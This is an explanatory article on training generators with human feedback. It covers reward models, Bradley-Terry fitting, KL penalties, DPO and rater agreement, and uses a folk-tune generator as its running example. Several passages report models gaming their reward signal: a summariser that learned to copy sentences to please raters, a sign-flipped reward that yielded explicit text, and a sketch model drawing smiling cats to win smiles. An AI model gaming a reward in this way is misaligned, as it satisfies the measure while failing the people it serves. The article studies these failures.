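# Human feedback as a training signal: direct ratings, online traces and simulated raters

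## When people are the only judge

Human feedback, in machine learning, is information from people about the quality of a system's outputs, which developers use to train the system. It matters most for work whose quality can't be tested any other way. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests. Both checks follow fixed rules, take almost no effort, and give the same result whoever repeats them. Software can also confirm that a folk tune stays in its key and has the right number of beats in every bar, but a tune can meet both requirements and still be bad, so someone has to listen to it to judge whether it is good.

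*TunesFormer* (2023) describes a system that writes short tunes in the style of Irish dance music, along with a collection of 216,284 Irish tunes in ABC notation, which writes melodies as ordinary text. Its developers computed two automatic measures on a thousand tunes from each model they tested, but they also asked thirteen Irish musicians to compare pairs of melodies. In each pair, one melody came from The Session, a website where players share tunes, and the other was a model's continuation of the opening two bars.

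### Imitation and reward

The generator is the AI system being trained, which here writes the tunes. Given some opening notes, it assigns a probability to every possible next note, picks one, and repeats the process until the tune ends. Training adjusts the generator's internal numbers to make some tunes more probable and others less. A training signal is any information the training procedure uses to determine which outputs to favour.

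The easiest training signal to obtain is a collection of existing work. Training gives the generator the first bars of a real tune, measures the probability it assigned to the note that actually came next, and raises that probability slightly. After a few hundred thousand tunes, the generator writes melodies typical of the collection. The collection carries some information about quality, since people seldom write down a tune that everyone dislikes. But training raises the probability of the best and dullest tunes alike. It also never uses tunes the generator has written, so it cannot correct faults that appear only in those tunes.

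Reinforcement learning trains a generator on its own output. The generator writes a tune, the tune receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-reward tunes more probable and low-reward tunes less probable. The process then repeats. The generator learns from differences in quality between tunes, which a collection of existing tunes doesn't record.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, made the same point about text: predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. People preferred the outputs of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had learned by imitating text. Reward doesn't fully explain this preference, because the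 smaller model had also learned to imitate demonstrations that hired raters wrote. But raters ranked models trained on demonstrations above plain GPT-3, and models trained further by reinforcement learning above those.

### The case for a stand-in

The reward for a tune has to come from somewhere. The usual reasoning about where runs like this:

1. No formula captures the quality of a tune.
2. Human judgement is what quality consists in, or else the best evidence for it.
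3. Training needs more judgements than people can give.
4. So something must judge in their place.

A reward model, a trace or a simulated rater can stand in for human judges. A reward model is trained on human judgements and gives an output a score that predicts how people would judge it. A trace is a record of behaviour, such as a vote or a reuse, left for some purpose other than training. A simulated rater, usually a language model, predicts the verdict of a particular person or kind of person.

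The premise about formulas is well supported. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, describes the older automatic measures, which count how many words an output shares with a reference text. Their scores often match human opinion poorly, especially after developers have optimised a model for them. This is partly because there are many good ways to say the same thing. Music has a similar problem. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that Fréchet Audio Distance, a standard measure, compares a whole body of generated audio with a whole body of real audio, so developers can't use it to judge which of two clips is better.

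Formulas can still catch bad work, such as a tune with a broken rhythm. The difficulty begins once the work is competent, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) suggests how abruptly. The researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and of matching length. On these pairs, the usual kind of reward model picked the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, a fall of 42 percentage points, where chance would give 50%. This supports the premise but casts doubt on the conclusion, because a reward model is one of the things supposed to judge in people's place.

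"Human judgement" in the next premise can mean what people like on hearing a tune, or what they would endorse on reflection, after playing it for a month and finding out where it came from. These can easily differ. *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025) reports that players of Irish traditional music care about authenticity and provenance, that many see themselves as keepers of the tradition, and that many have reacted badly to AI tools that synthesise new tunes from it. Such a player might enjoy a generated jig in a blind test and disown it on learning its source, without being mistaken either time.

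*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes an early experiment that trained a small language model to summarise articles, using 60,000 choices by hired raters. The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The raters strongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article to summaries that people had written, although the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the message better. The researchers' explanation was that a rater who wants to finish quickly can simply pick whichever summary copies. The model learned to satisfy the raters' preference by copying, and on news articles only 2.5% of its sentences were new. The researchers found 29 of 30 such summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 from the model before this training.

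Whether a rater can be wrong also depends on which definition of a good tune the developer adopts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence, about a fact or about what a community thinks, which better evidence can outweigh. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict gives the designers a reason to act whether or not the designers agree. Coyne thinks a lone rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and designers who have agreed to abide by the result. Raters come close to being authorities if a good tune is simply one that people like now, but if it is one they would endorse on reflection, a verdict reached in twenty seconds is only weak evidence.

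Suppose the tune generator trains for 2,000 rounds and writes 500 pairs of tunes in each round, and a person chooses the better tune in each pair. That makes one million judgements. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above 50 dollars an hour on some rating assignments. At 50 dollars an hour, the judgements would cost about 280,000 dollars.

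Twenty seconds is a low estimate for music. Raters for Ma and colleagues listened to each clip for 22.8 seconds on average, so a pair took over 45 seconds. At that rate, a million pairs would take about 12,700 hours. Getting three opinions on each pair for a single training run would take 38,000 hours and cost $1.9 million.

These are large sums for a university but small ones for a leading AI company. According to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractor projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand people. Ten thousand people could complete 5,600 hours of rating in a little over half an hour each. So if the premise is about total labour, it does not hold for everyone.

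The argument is stronger as a claim about timing. Reinforcement learning needs ratings of the tunes the generator is writing now, and the next round can't start until they arrive. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, about half an hour passed between generating a sample and getting the raters' answer back. With that delay, 2,000 rounds would involve a thousand hours of waiting, or about six weeks. The researchers also reported that they often noticed a drop in the quality of the ratings only after training had finished. Developers train more than once, and they would have to assemble the ten thousand again for every change to the generator.

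Some uses of human judgement, however, do not need a stand-in. *Bridging the Gap* describes a method in which people mark outputs as good or bad and the generator then imitates the good ones. For example, a developer could have musicians pick the best thousand of ten thousand generated tunes and train the generator on those. The drawbacks are that the generator learns nothing from the nine thousand rejected tunes and that the musicians must come back once its output has changed. Long training against a reward still needs a stand-in, but that need does not show whether any particular stand-in is accurate.

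In practice, people judge a small share of the examples and a model judges the rest. Ma and colleagues collected 4,027 comparisons from 31 human raters, roughly 51 hours of listening, and had a language model that accepts audio label another 110,000 pairs.

### Forms of direct feedback

Direct feedback is a judgement that a person gives on request. It comes in several forms, and according to *Bridging the Gap*, simpler forms are generally easier to collect and train on but carry less information.

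A score is a number for one output, such as three stars out of five for a tune. It places the tune on an absolute scale, so a developer can compare tunes that no single person heard together. But one rater may give three stars where another gives four, and a five-point scale is too coarse to separate two tunes of nearly equal merit. According to the survey, reducing a complex output to one number can also be a hard and poorly defined task for the rater.

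A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), participants heard two ten-second clips and had to choose one in answer to the question "What music clip do you prefer?" Raters making such choices don't have to agree on what a score of three means, and the Bradley-Terry model turns many of their choices into scores. But a single choice doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was, or whether either clip was any good. Ma and colleagues recovered some of this information by asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each choice. They also asked separately which clip was the better music and which followed the instructions better. The two answers favoured different clips in 18% of votes, which a single question about preference would have hidden.

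A ranking puts several outputs in order, so ranking K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine replies at a time and so obtained between 6 and 36 comparisons from each ranking. These comparisons are not independent, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new cases. A ranking, too, leaves out how much better each output is than the next. Tunes are also harder to rank than text, because a listener has to remember all nine, whereas a reader can look back over the page.

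In an edit, a musician corrects the tune, for example by rewriting the last two bars. The edit shows where the fault was and what would have been better, which a numerical score never does, but it doesn't show how much the fault mattered. Editing takes skill, and it suits tunes that are nearly right, because there is little point in correcting a tune that has no musical idea in it.

A written critique gives reasons, such as "the second half wanders". It is the most informative form of feedback for a person to read and the hardest to turn into a reward. It may also lead to less disagreement between raters. The OpenAI researchers who ran the summarising experiment came to suspect that comparison was the wrong task, because it makes a rater weigh different kinds of fault against each other. Two raters may disagree about a summary's worst problem but still accept that each has found a real one.

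An involuntary reaction is a response that the listener does not choose to give, such as a laugh, a tapping foot or a faster pulse, recorded while a tune plays. It is a borderline form of human feedback, since the listener agreed to take part but gives no judgment. It measures engagement before politeness or theory can interfere. However, it does not show what caused the reaction, or often whether the reaction was positive or negative, because a pulse can quicken from delight or irritation.

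Commercial work mixes forms of feedback. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that a contractor judging ChatGPT for OpenAI reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or candour.

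### How often raters agree

The classic figures on how often people choose the same one of two outputs come from Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. Their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce higher agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and researchers usually correct for this with a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the simplest version, 72.6% becomes (72.6 − 50)/50, or about 0.45.

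Newer figures are similar. In the music data of Ma and colleagues, raters agreed on 72.4% of judgements of musical quality, with a corrected value of 0.447. When three raters re-judged the 500 test pairs, their choices matched the original labels 75.2% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed on 71.4%. The corrected value was 0.503 for reports on law and 0.348 for reports on the arts. Agreement on fiction is not always lower. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of overall preferences between stories.

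Agreement rates depend on the pairs being compared as well as the people judging them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two outputs of the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a rough machine summary and a human one. Agreement would therefore probably fall as a music generator improves and its tunes get closer in quality, even if people's judgement doesn't get worse.

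Agreement rose to about 95% in cases the researchers had discussed with each other. This might be because reflection brings people to a shared standard that their first impressions obscure, or because colleagues give way to one another. The rise in agreement alone is not enough to tell which.

Developers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for a model that stands in for them, and the research-report study does so explicitly with its 71.4%. This ceiling is too low, because two people disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the majority. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If they split two to one on the rest, a model that always gave the majority's choice would match a randomly picked expert on 57.8% of pairs plus two-thirds of the other 42.2%, or about 86%. The real limit is probably lower, since a majority of three partly reflects chance,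 but a reward model can still legitimately score a little above human agreement.

Whether raters should agree depends on their role. Coyne argues that agreement is a fair test when raters are applying a single standard, either the designers' taste or a matter of fact, but not when they represent a population whose members differ. If half of all listeners like slow airs and half cannot bear them, a panel in full agreement is a bad sample. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) makes the related point that when agreement about creative writing is near chance, a majority vote mostly reflects who happened to be on the panel.

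Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements were about values, and it is easier to have a feeling about two jigs, but a rater who has already judged hundreds of jigs that day may well have no real preference either.

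High agreement among hired raters can mislead too, because they may all pick the copied summary when the researchers would not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper behind OpenAI's summarising experiment, reports how often people agreed on the best of four outputs, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time on one summarising task and 38% on judging whether a text was positive in tone.

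### Ratings that people did not make

All these figures rest on the assumption that a person did the rating. In September 2026 Cox reported in 404 Media, a technology news site, that some contractors had used AI instead. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed, all of whom had worked on OpenAI's models, said that people had lost the work for this. One said it was the surest way to be removed quickly and that "tons" had been caught, in a workforce of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a firm that supplies such contractors, told the site that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

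The evidence is a handful of anonymous accounts and some internal documents, and nobody has published a rate. The documents also suggest why a rate would be hard to get. Under their instructions, reviewers who check other contractors' work must judge the overall pattern and not use AI detectors, which the documents describe as unreliable. Signs include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written text, so when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks accordingly, the time taken is almost the only evidence.

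Checking how often raters agree would not necessarily help. If several contractors consult the same chatbot, their answers will probably match more often than independent human answers do, which will make the data look cleaner. The developer would then be training on ratings from a simulated rater it had neither chosen nor tested, while paying for human ones.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention, or picking the worst output on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is roughly right for random choices, which weaken the signal without biasing it. A deliberately reversed choice does more damage because it cancels an honest one.

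## Learning to predict a rater's choice

Developers usually fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons so that, as often as possible, it scores the output the rater chose above the other one. This method treats every recorded choice as the rater's real preference, so a careless or faked answer counts as much as a considered one.

### From choices to scores

Fitting needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If tune 1 has score r₁ and tune 2 has score r₂, then

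P(rater picks tune 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose a generator continues the same opening bars in three ways, and tune A scores 2, tune B scores 1 and tune C scores 0. The score gap between A and B is 1. Since exp(−1) is 0.368, the predicted probability that a rater picks A over B is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%.

| Pair | Score gap | Chance that a rater picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% |
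| B and C | 1 | 73% |
| A and C | 2 | 88% |

If two tunes have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater picks either one is 50%. Each point of difference between the scores multiplies the odds that the rater picks the higher-scoring tune by 2.72. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in much the same way.

In practice the developer has the choices and wants the scores. The procedure starts with arbitrary scores and measures how badly they predict the data. For each comparison it takes the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made, takes the logarithm, and reverses the sign. The sum over all comparisons is the negative log-likelihood:

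loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ(z) is short for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Say 100 raters compare A with B and 73 pick A. If the two scores are equal, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 1, it falls to 0.58. With a gap of 3 the model gives A a 95% chance, and although the 73 expected choices now cost almost nothing, the other 27 cost about 3 each and the average rises to 0.86. The loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so that is where the fitting settles.

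Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two sets of scores predict the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So if raters only compare continuations of the same opening, two tunes with different openings can both score 2 without being equally good. Developers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, shifted its scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

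The formula also assumes that tunes lie on a single line from worse to better. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, no set of scores fits. The closest fit gives all three tunes the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Such cycles could easily arise if raters attend to rhythm in one pair and melody in the next.

The method so far scores only tunes that people have heard. To score new ones, the developer takes a language model that can already process tunes as text and adds a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to lower the same loss. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a reward model trained only on comparisons of Reddit post summaries agreed with raters on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve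 a summary, the model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and other people preferred it in 84.1%. But the model was biased toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Accuracy improves slowly with more data. In the same experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added roughly three points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

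### Training the generator on the score

The reward model scores the generator's outputs during training, so nobody has to listen to them. In one common version, the generator produces, say, eight continuations of the same opening, and the reward for each is its score minus the average score of the eight.

Each tune is compared with the average, so the general level of the scores cancels out here too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) relies on this in trying to replace an expert grader of short stories with a cheap one. The two graders had to agree only on a story's advantage (how much better it is than what the generator would be expected to write), not on its absolute mark.

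Left to chase the score alone, the generator would drift towards tunes unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model is guessing. So developers charge it for moving. The full objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the opening, y is the tune, π is the generator in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the tunes the generator now writes, where the ratio is how many times more probable training has made a tune. The number β scales the penalty. If training has made a tune 20 times more probable and β is 0.1, the tune's score drops by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3.

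The penalty keeps the generator near material that the reward model can score reliably, and it also discourages the generator from writing one high-scoring tune repeatedly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters judged whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. When a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the generator close to ordinary language, the generator learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had been instructed to mark very low. In the same experiments, a weaker penalty let the generator get a higher reward but made its writing less natural.

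The objective has an exact solution. The ideal generator multiplies each tune's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose A, B and C start equally likely. With β at 1, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the ideal generator writes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. Halving β raises A to 87% and lowers C to under 2%. Nobody can compute this solution for real tunes, because the rescaling requires summing over every possible tune. Reinforcement learning only approaches it, and in the 2019 experiments a noticeable gap remained after two million samples.

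### Best of n and direct preference optimisation

A developer can use a reward model without training the generator. The generator writes n tunes, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 15, that tune will on average outscore about 94% of what the generator writes. The method is easy to set up, but the generator has to write fifteen tunes for each one kept, and it can't produce anything it wasn't already able to write. Researchers also use the method to compare reward signals. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that picking summaries by ROUGE, an older word-overlap measure, improved quality less than picking them by the reward model, and that the gains stopped sooner.

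Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above. If the ideal generator's probabilities follow from the scores, then the scores also follow from the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term contains the sum that nobody can compute, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same opening. In the example, A rose from 33.3% to 66.5% and B fell from 33.3% to 24.5%. The logs of those two ratios are 0.69 and −0.31, so the gap between them is 1, the same as the gap in score that we started with.

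DPO therefore puts the generator's own probabilities where the scores used to be. For a pair in which the rater preferred w to l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)))

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. At the start π equals π₀, so the predicted chance of every choice is 50%. With β at 0.1, reaching 73% means changing the ratio between the two tunes' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. This sounds enormous, but over a tune of 200 notes it comes to about 5% a note.

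DPO still assumes that raters choose as Bradley–Terry describes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution can represent every pattern of preferences that the formula allows. The practical limits come from the data. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, which should come from π₀ or something close to it. If the pairs came from elsewhere, they advise first training π₀ to imitate the preferred outputs. When each pair has only one judgement, the data look unanimous, and the loss always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected outputs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is only implicit, through π₀ in the formula.

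In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run. DPO uses the generator's own probabilities to predict what raters will choose, instead of training a separate reward model, so any flaws in the comparisons carry over into those probabilities.

### From backflips to summaries

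The modern form of the method comes from work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down or demonstrate. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds.

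With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as when trained on the task's true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The best-known result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, though nobody had written a reward for them. That took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

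They chose comparisons because people gave more consistent answers that way than with absolute scores. They allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of any choice then never falls below 5%, so one wrong click on an obvious pair can't dominate the fit. To decide which clips to show, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

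The timing of the comparisons mattered more. The learner, the raters and the reward model all worked at once, so raters kept judging the learner's current behavior. In Pong, when the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the game. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

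*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* extended the method to language models in 2019. Raters picked the best of four texts, so they could compare more options each time they read an opening. The style tasks needed only 5,000 of these choices, far fewer than the summarising task, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers collected judgements throughout training, as in the 2017 design, but concluded that this made debugging and quality control too hard and recommended collecting them in batches.

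A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did so. Its researchers sent large batches of pairs to raters, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters and researchers agreed 77% of the time, up from 46% on a similar task the year before, although the earlier task was to pick the best of four, which is harder to agree on than the better of two. The team used 64,832 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of this difference was due to length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their results by about five percentage points.

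### Reward models that write out reasons

The design from 2020 is still in use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry models trained on a much larger preference collection, curated by people and AI systems together. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, ahead of every earlier model tested, including ones that write out their reasoning. For writing tasks, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) uses the same Bradley–Terry loss with different training data, producing better and worse texts by dropping requirements from the task.

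The main newer design is the generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that first classifies the task. For a mathematical question, it solves the problem and checks the answers against its own solution. For open-ended conversation, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, assesses both replies against it and picks one. The model first learns to imitate assessments from a stronger model, which is shown the raters' choice and writes a justification for it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matches the human label and −1 when it doesn't.

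Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, have the model write its own principles and a critique, then score each reply from 1 to 10. The writing varies between attempts, so the model can judge the same replies several times and add up the scores. Eight attempts give totals from 8 to 80, which can separate replies that would tie on a ten-point scale. A plain scalar model returns the same number every time, so repeated attempts don't help it. The quality of the principles matters. On a hard set of chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% when it used only those of its principles that had earlier led to correct verdicts.

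Writing out reasoning for every score takes time, and training a generator requires many scores. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has the model write its reasoning only when it is uncertain. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs: the model writes rubrics and an assessment, and a scalar model then computes the score from its internal state just before the written mark. Raters' explanations can also help. *RRC* (2026) trained generative reward models on 40,500 comparisons with raters' written feedback, using that feedback as the reasons the models should learn to give.

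It is unclear how much the reasoning helps with matters of taste. Chen and colleagues' largest model averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, while the best scalar model they compared averaged 78.8. But much of that lead came from mathematics, where their model scored 91.8% and the previous best was 73%. On the oldest of the three benchmarks, the scalar model scored 95.1 and theirs scored 90.9.

### A model of the verdict

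A reward model models a person in the sense that it predicts what someone will choose, though it need not reach that choice the way a person does. Its input usually doesn't identify the rater, so it gives a response the same score for every rater. That score describes a kind of average rater, who may not resemble any of the real ones.

Two musicians may prefer tune A to tune B for opposite reasons. One likes A because it sounds familiar, and the other because its third bar surprised him. The data contain two identical records, "A beat B", so a reward model fitted to either person's answer would give A the same score. If the generator then wrote a version of A with a more conventional third bar, the first musician would like it better and the second would like it less. The reward model would still score the new version, even though the two records give no grounds for predicting either reaction.

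How the reward model reaches a correct prediction hardly matters for tunes much like those already judged. It starts to matter when the generator writes tunes for which the possible reasons behind the raters' choices lead to different predictions, and training pushes the generator to write such tunes. In the 2019 summarising experiment, for example, the raters' choices fitted both "this summary is accurate" and "this summary copies the article", and the researchers could not establish that their reward model had learned to reward anything beyond copying.

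When a reward model writes out its reasons, researchers can compare them with the raters' reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke raters' written explanations into separate points and measured how many of those points a model also gave among its top five. In one example, a user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Raters rejected the first response because, among other faults, it left out the name and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also rejected it but gave none of the raters' four points. It preferred the other response because that one announced that it was under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled its options clearly. The larger o3 reached the same verdict and gave three of the raters' points.

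Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the raters' reasons. Training on verdicts alone made this worse. One model's recovery rate fell from 25% to 21% on general tasks and from 24% to 17% on creative writing, while the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct verdict earned little unless the reasons also matched. The recovery rate rose to 37% on general tasks but only to 25% on creative writing, compared with 24% before any of this training. Still, a generator trained against this reward model scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, against 62% for one trained against the verdict-only version, so better reasons seem to have improved the training signal.

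Two people who pick the same story may also share few reasons, so 100% is probably the wrong standard for these percentages. A model can also write its explanation to fit a verdict it has already reached, in which case a match with a rater's explanation would not mean that the two judged alike. Raters may also click first and work out why afterwards.

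## Direct feedback in pictures, music and fiction

The oldest way of steering a picture generator by human judgement is interactive evolution, which used no reward model. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) described programs that grow plant shapes, textures and animations from "genes", which are numbers and formulas that the computer can alter at random. The computer shows a batch of variants, the user picks the ones they like, and the program mutates and combines those to make the next batch. The user doesn't need to know what any of the formulas do.

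### Pictures

Interactive evolution tires users because it builds no model of what they like. The program has only the user's selections to work from, so the pictures improve only while the user keeps choosing. A hundred batches of sixteen means looking at 1,600 pictures, and a tired user starts to click carelessly.

One remedy is to divide the work among many people. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes an exhibition piece in which visitors selected pictures by where they stood, and the computer replaced the rest with altered offspring of the selected ones. Nobody had to choose for long, but the pictures evolved towards whatever made passers-by stop. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) instead trained a neural network on a user's ratings of evolved pictures and let it choose in the user's place. Their network was effectively a reward model, more than twenty years before Christiano and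 colleagues trained theirs on video clips.

A third way to spare viewers effort is to record their facial expressions instead of asking for ratings. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Learning via social awareness*, using a model that draws simple sketches of things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They first ran a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches to check whether facial expressions were related to ratings of quality. Ratings rose with expressions of contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and fell with expressions of concentration, which mostly meant frowning (−0.58). They then recorded 28 people's webcam reactions to 334 sketches. They trained one network to predict the reaction from the sketch model's internal code for each drawing, and a second to shift those codes towards drawings with a better predicted reaction.

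The adjustment took only 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object. In a double-blind test, 79 new users preferred the adjusted model's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. It matters that these users chose between sketches, because Jaques and colleagues couldn't have told from smiles alone whether people thought a sketch was good. The adjusted model had started drawing cats with larger, smiling faces, and a smiling cat might well make someone smile even if they think it is badly drawn.

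Facial expressions were still an unreliable guide to whether people liked a sketch. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing, or at themselves on the webcam, and one user beamed at a scribble. They also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. So watching faces doesn't get rid of fatigue, and a system that reads them can record boredom with the session as dislike of the sketch.

By 2023 picture generators were good and popular enough for researchers to collect comparisons in bulk. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators to rate and rank generated pictures, which gave about 137,000 comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned a generator against the resulting reward model, and people preferred its pictures to the original's. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from visitors to a web app, who typed their own prompts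 and chose between two pictures. The dataset grew to more than half a million examples. A reward model trained on it matched users' choices about 70% of the time, slightly more often than human experts did. The same year Wallace and colleagues used these choices to train a picture generator by direct preference optimisation, and people again preferred the result to the original.

Later datasets are larger still (*HPSv3*, from 2025, has over a million comparisons), but the bigger change is in how the score is used to train the generator. Most picture generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the training methods into two families. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, as used for text. Because the reward model is itself a neural network, the second can calculate how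 a small change to the generator would alter the score, working backwards through the denoising steps. This gets more information from each picture, but the information is about the reward model's scoring, including its mistakes.

### One listener's experiment

The clearest failure was in music. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how Gwern Branwen tried, between November 2019 and January 2020, to improve a small language model that wrote folk tunes in ABC notation. He used the code OpenAI had released with its 2019 experiments and did all the rating himself.

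In each round, the generator wrote a batch of tunes, a script turned them into audio, and Branwen heard about ten seconds of each of two tunes and pressed a key for the first, the second or a tie. He thought a tune that started badly probably wouldn't turn out to be stellar, so he chose to hear more openings rather than whole tunes. The reward model then trained on all the ratings so far, and the generator trained against the reward model. He completed about 23 rounds. He could rate about 200 pairs in an hour before he had to stop, and he couldn't do anything else at the same time, because he would forget the first tune by the end of the second. He spent over 40 hours and recorded 7,429 rated pairs, though he made a little fewer judgements than that, because he entered each tie as two ratings, one in each direction.

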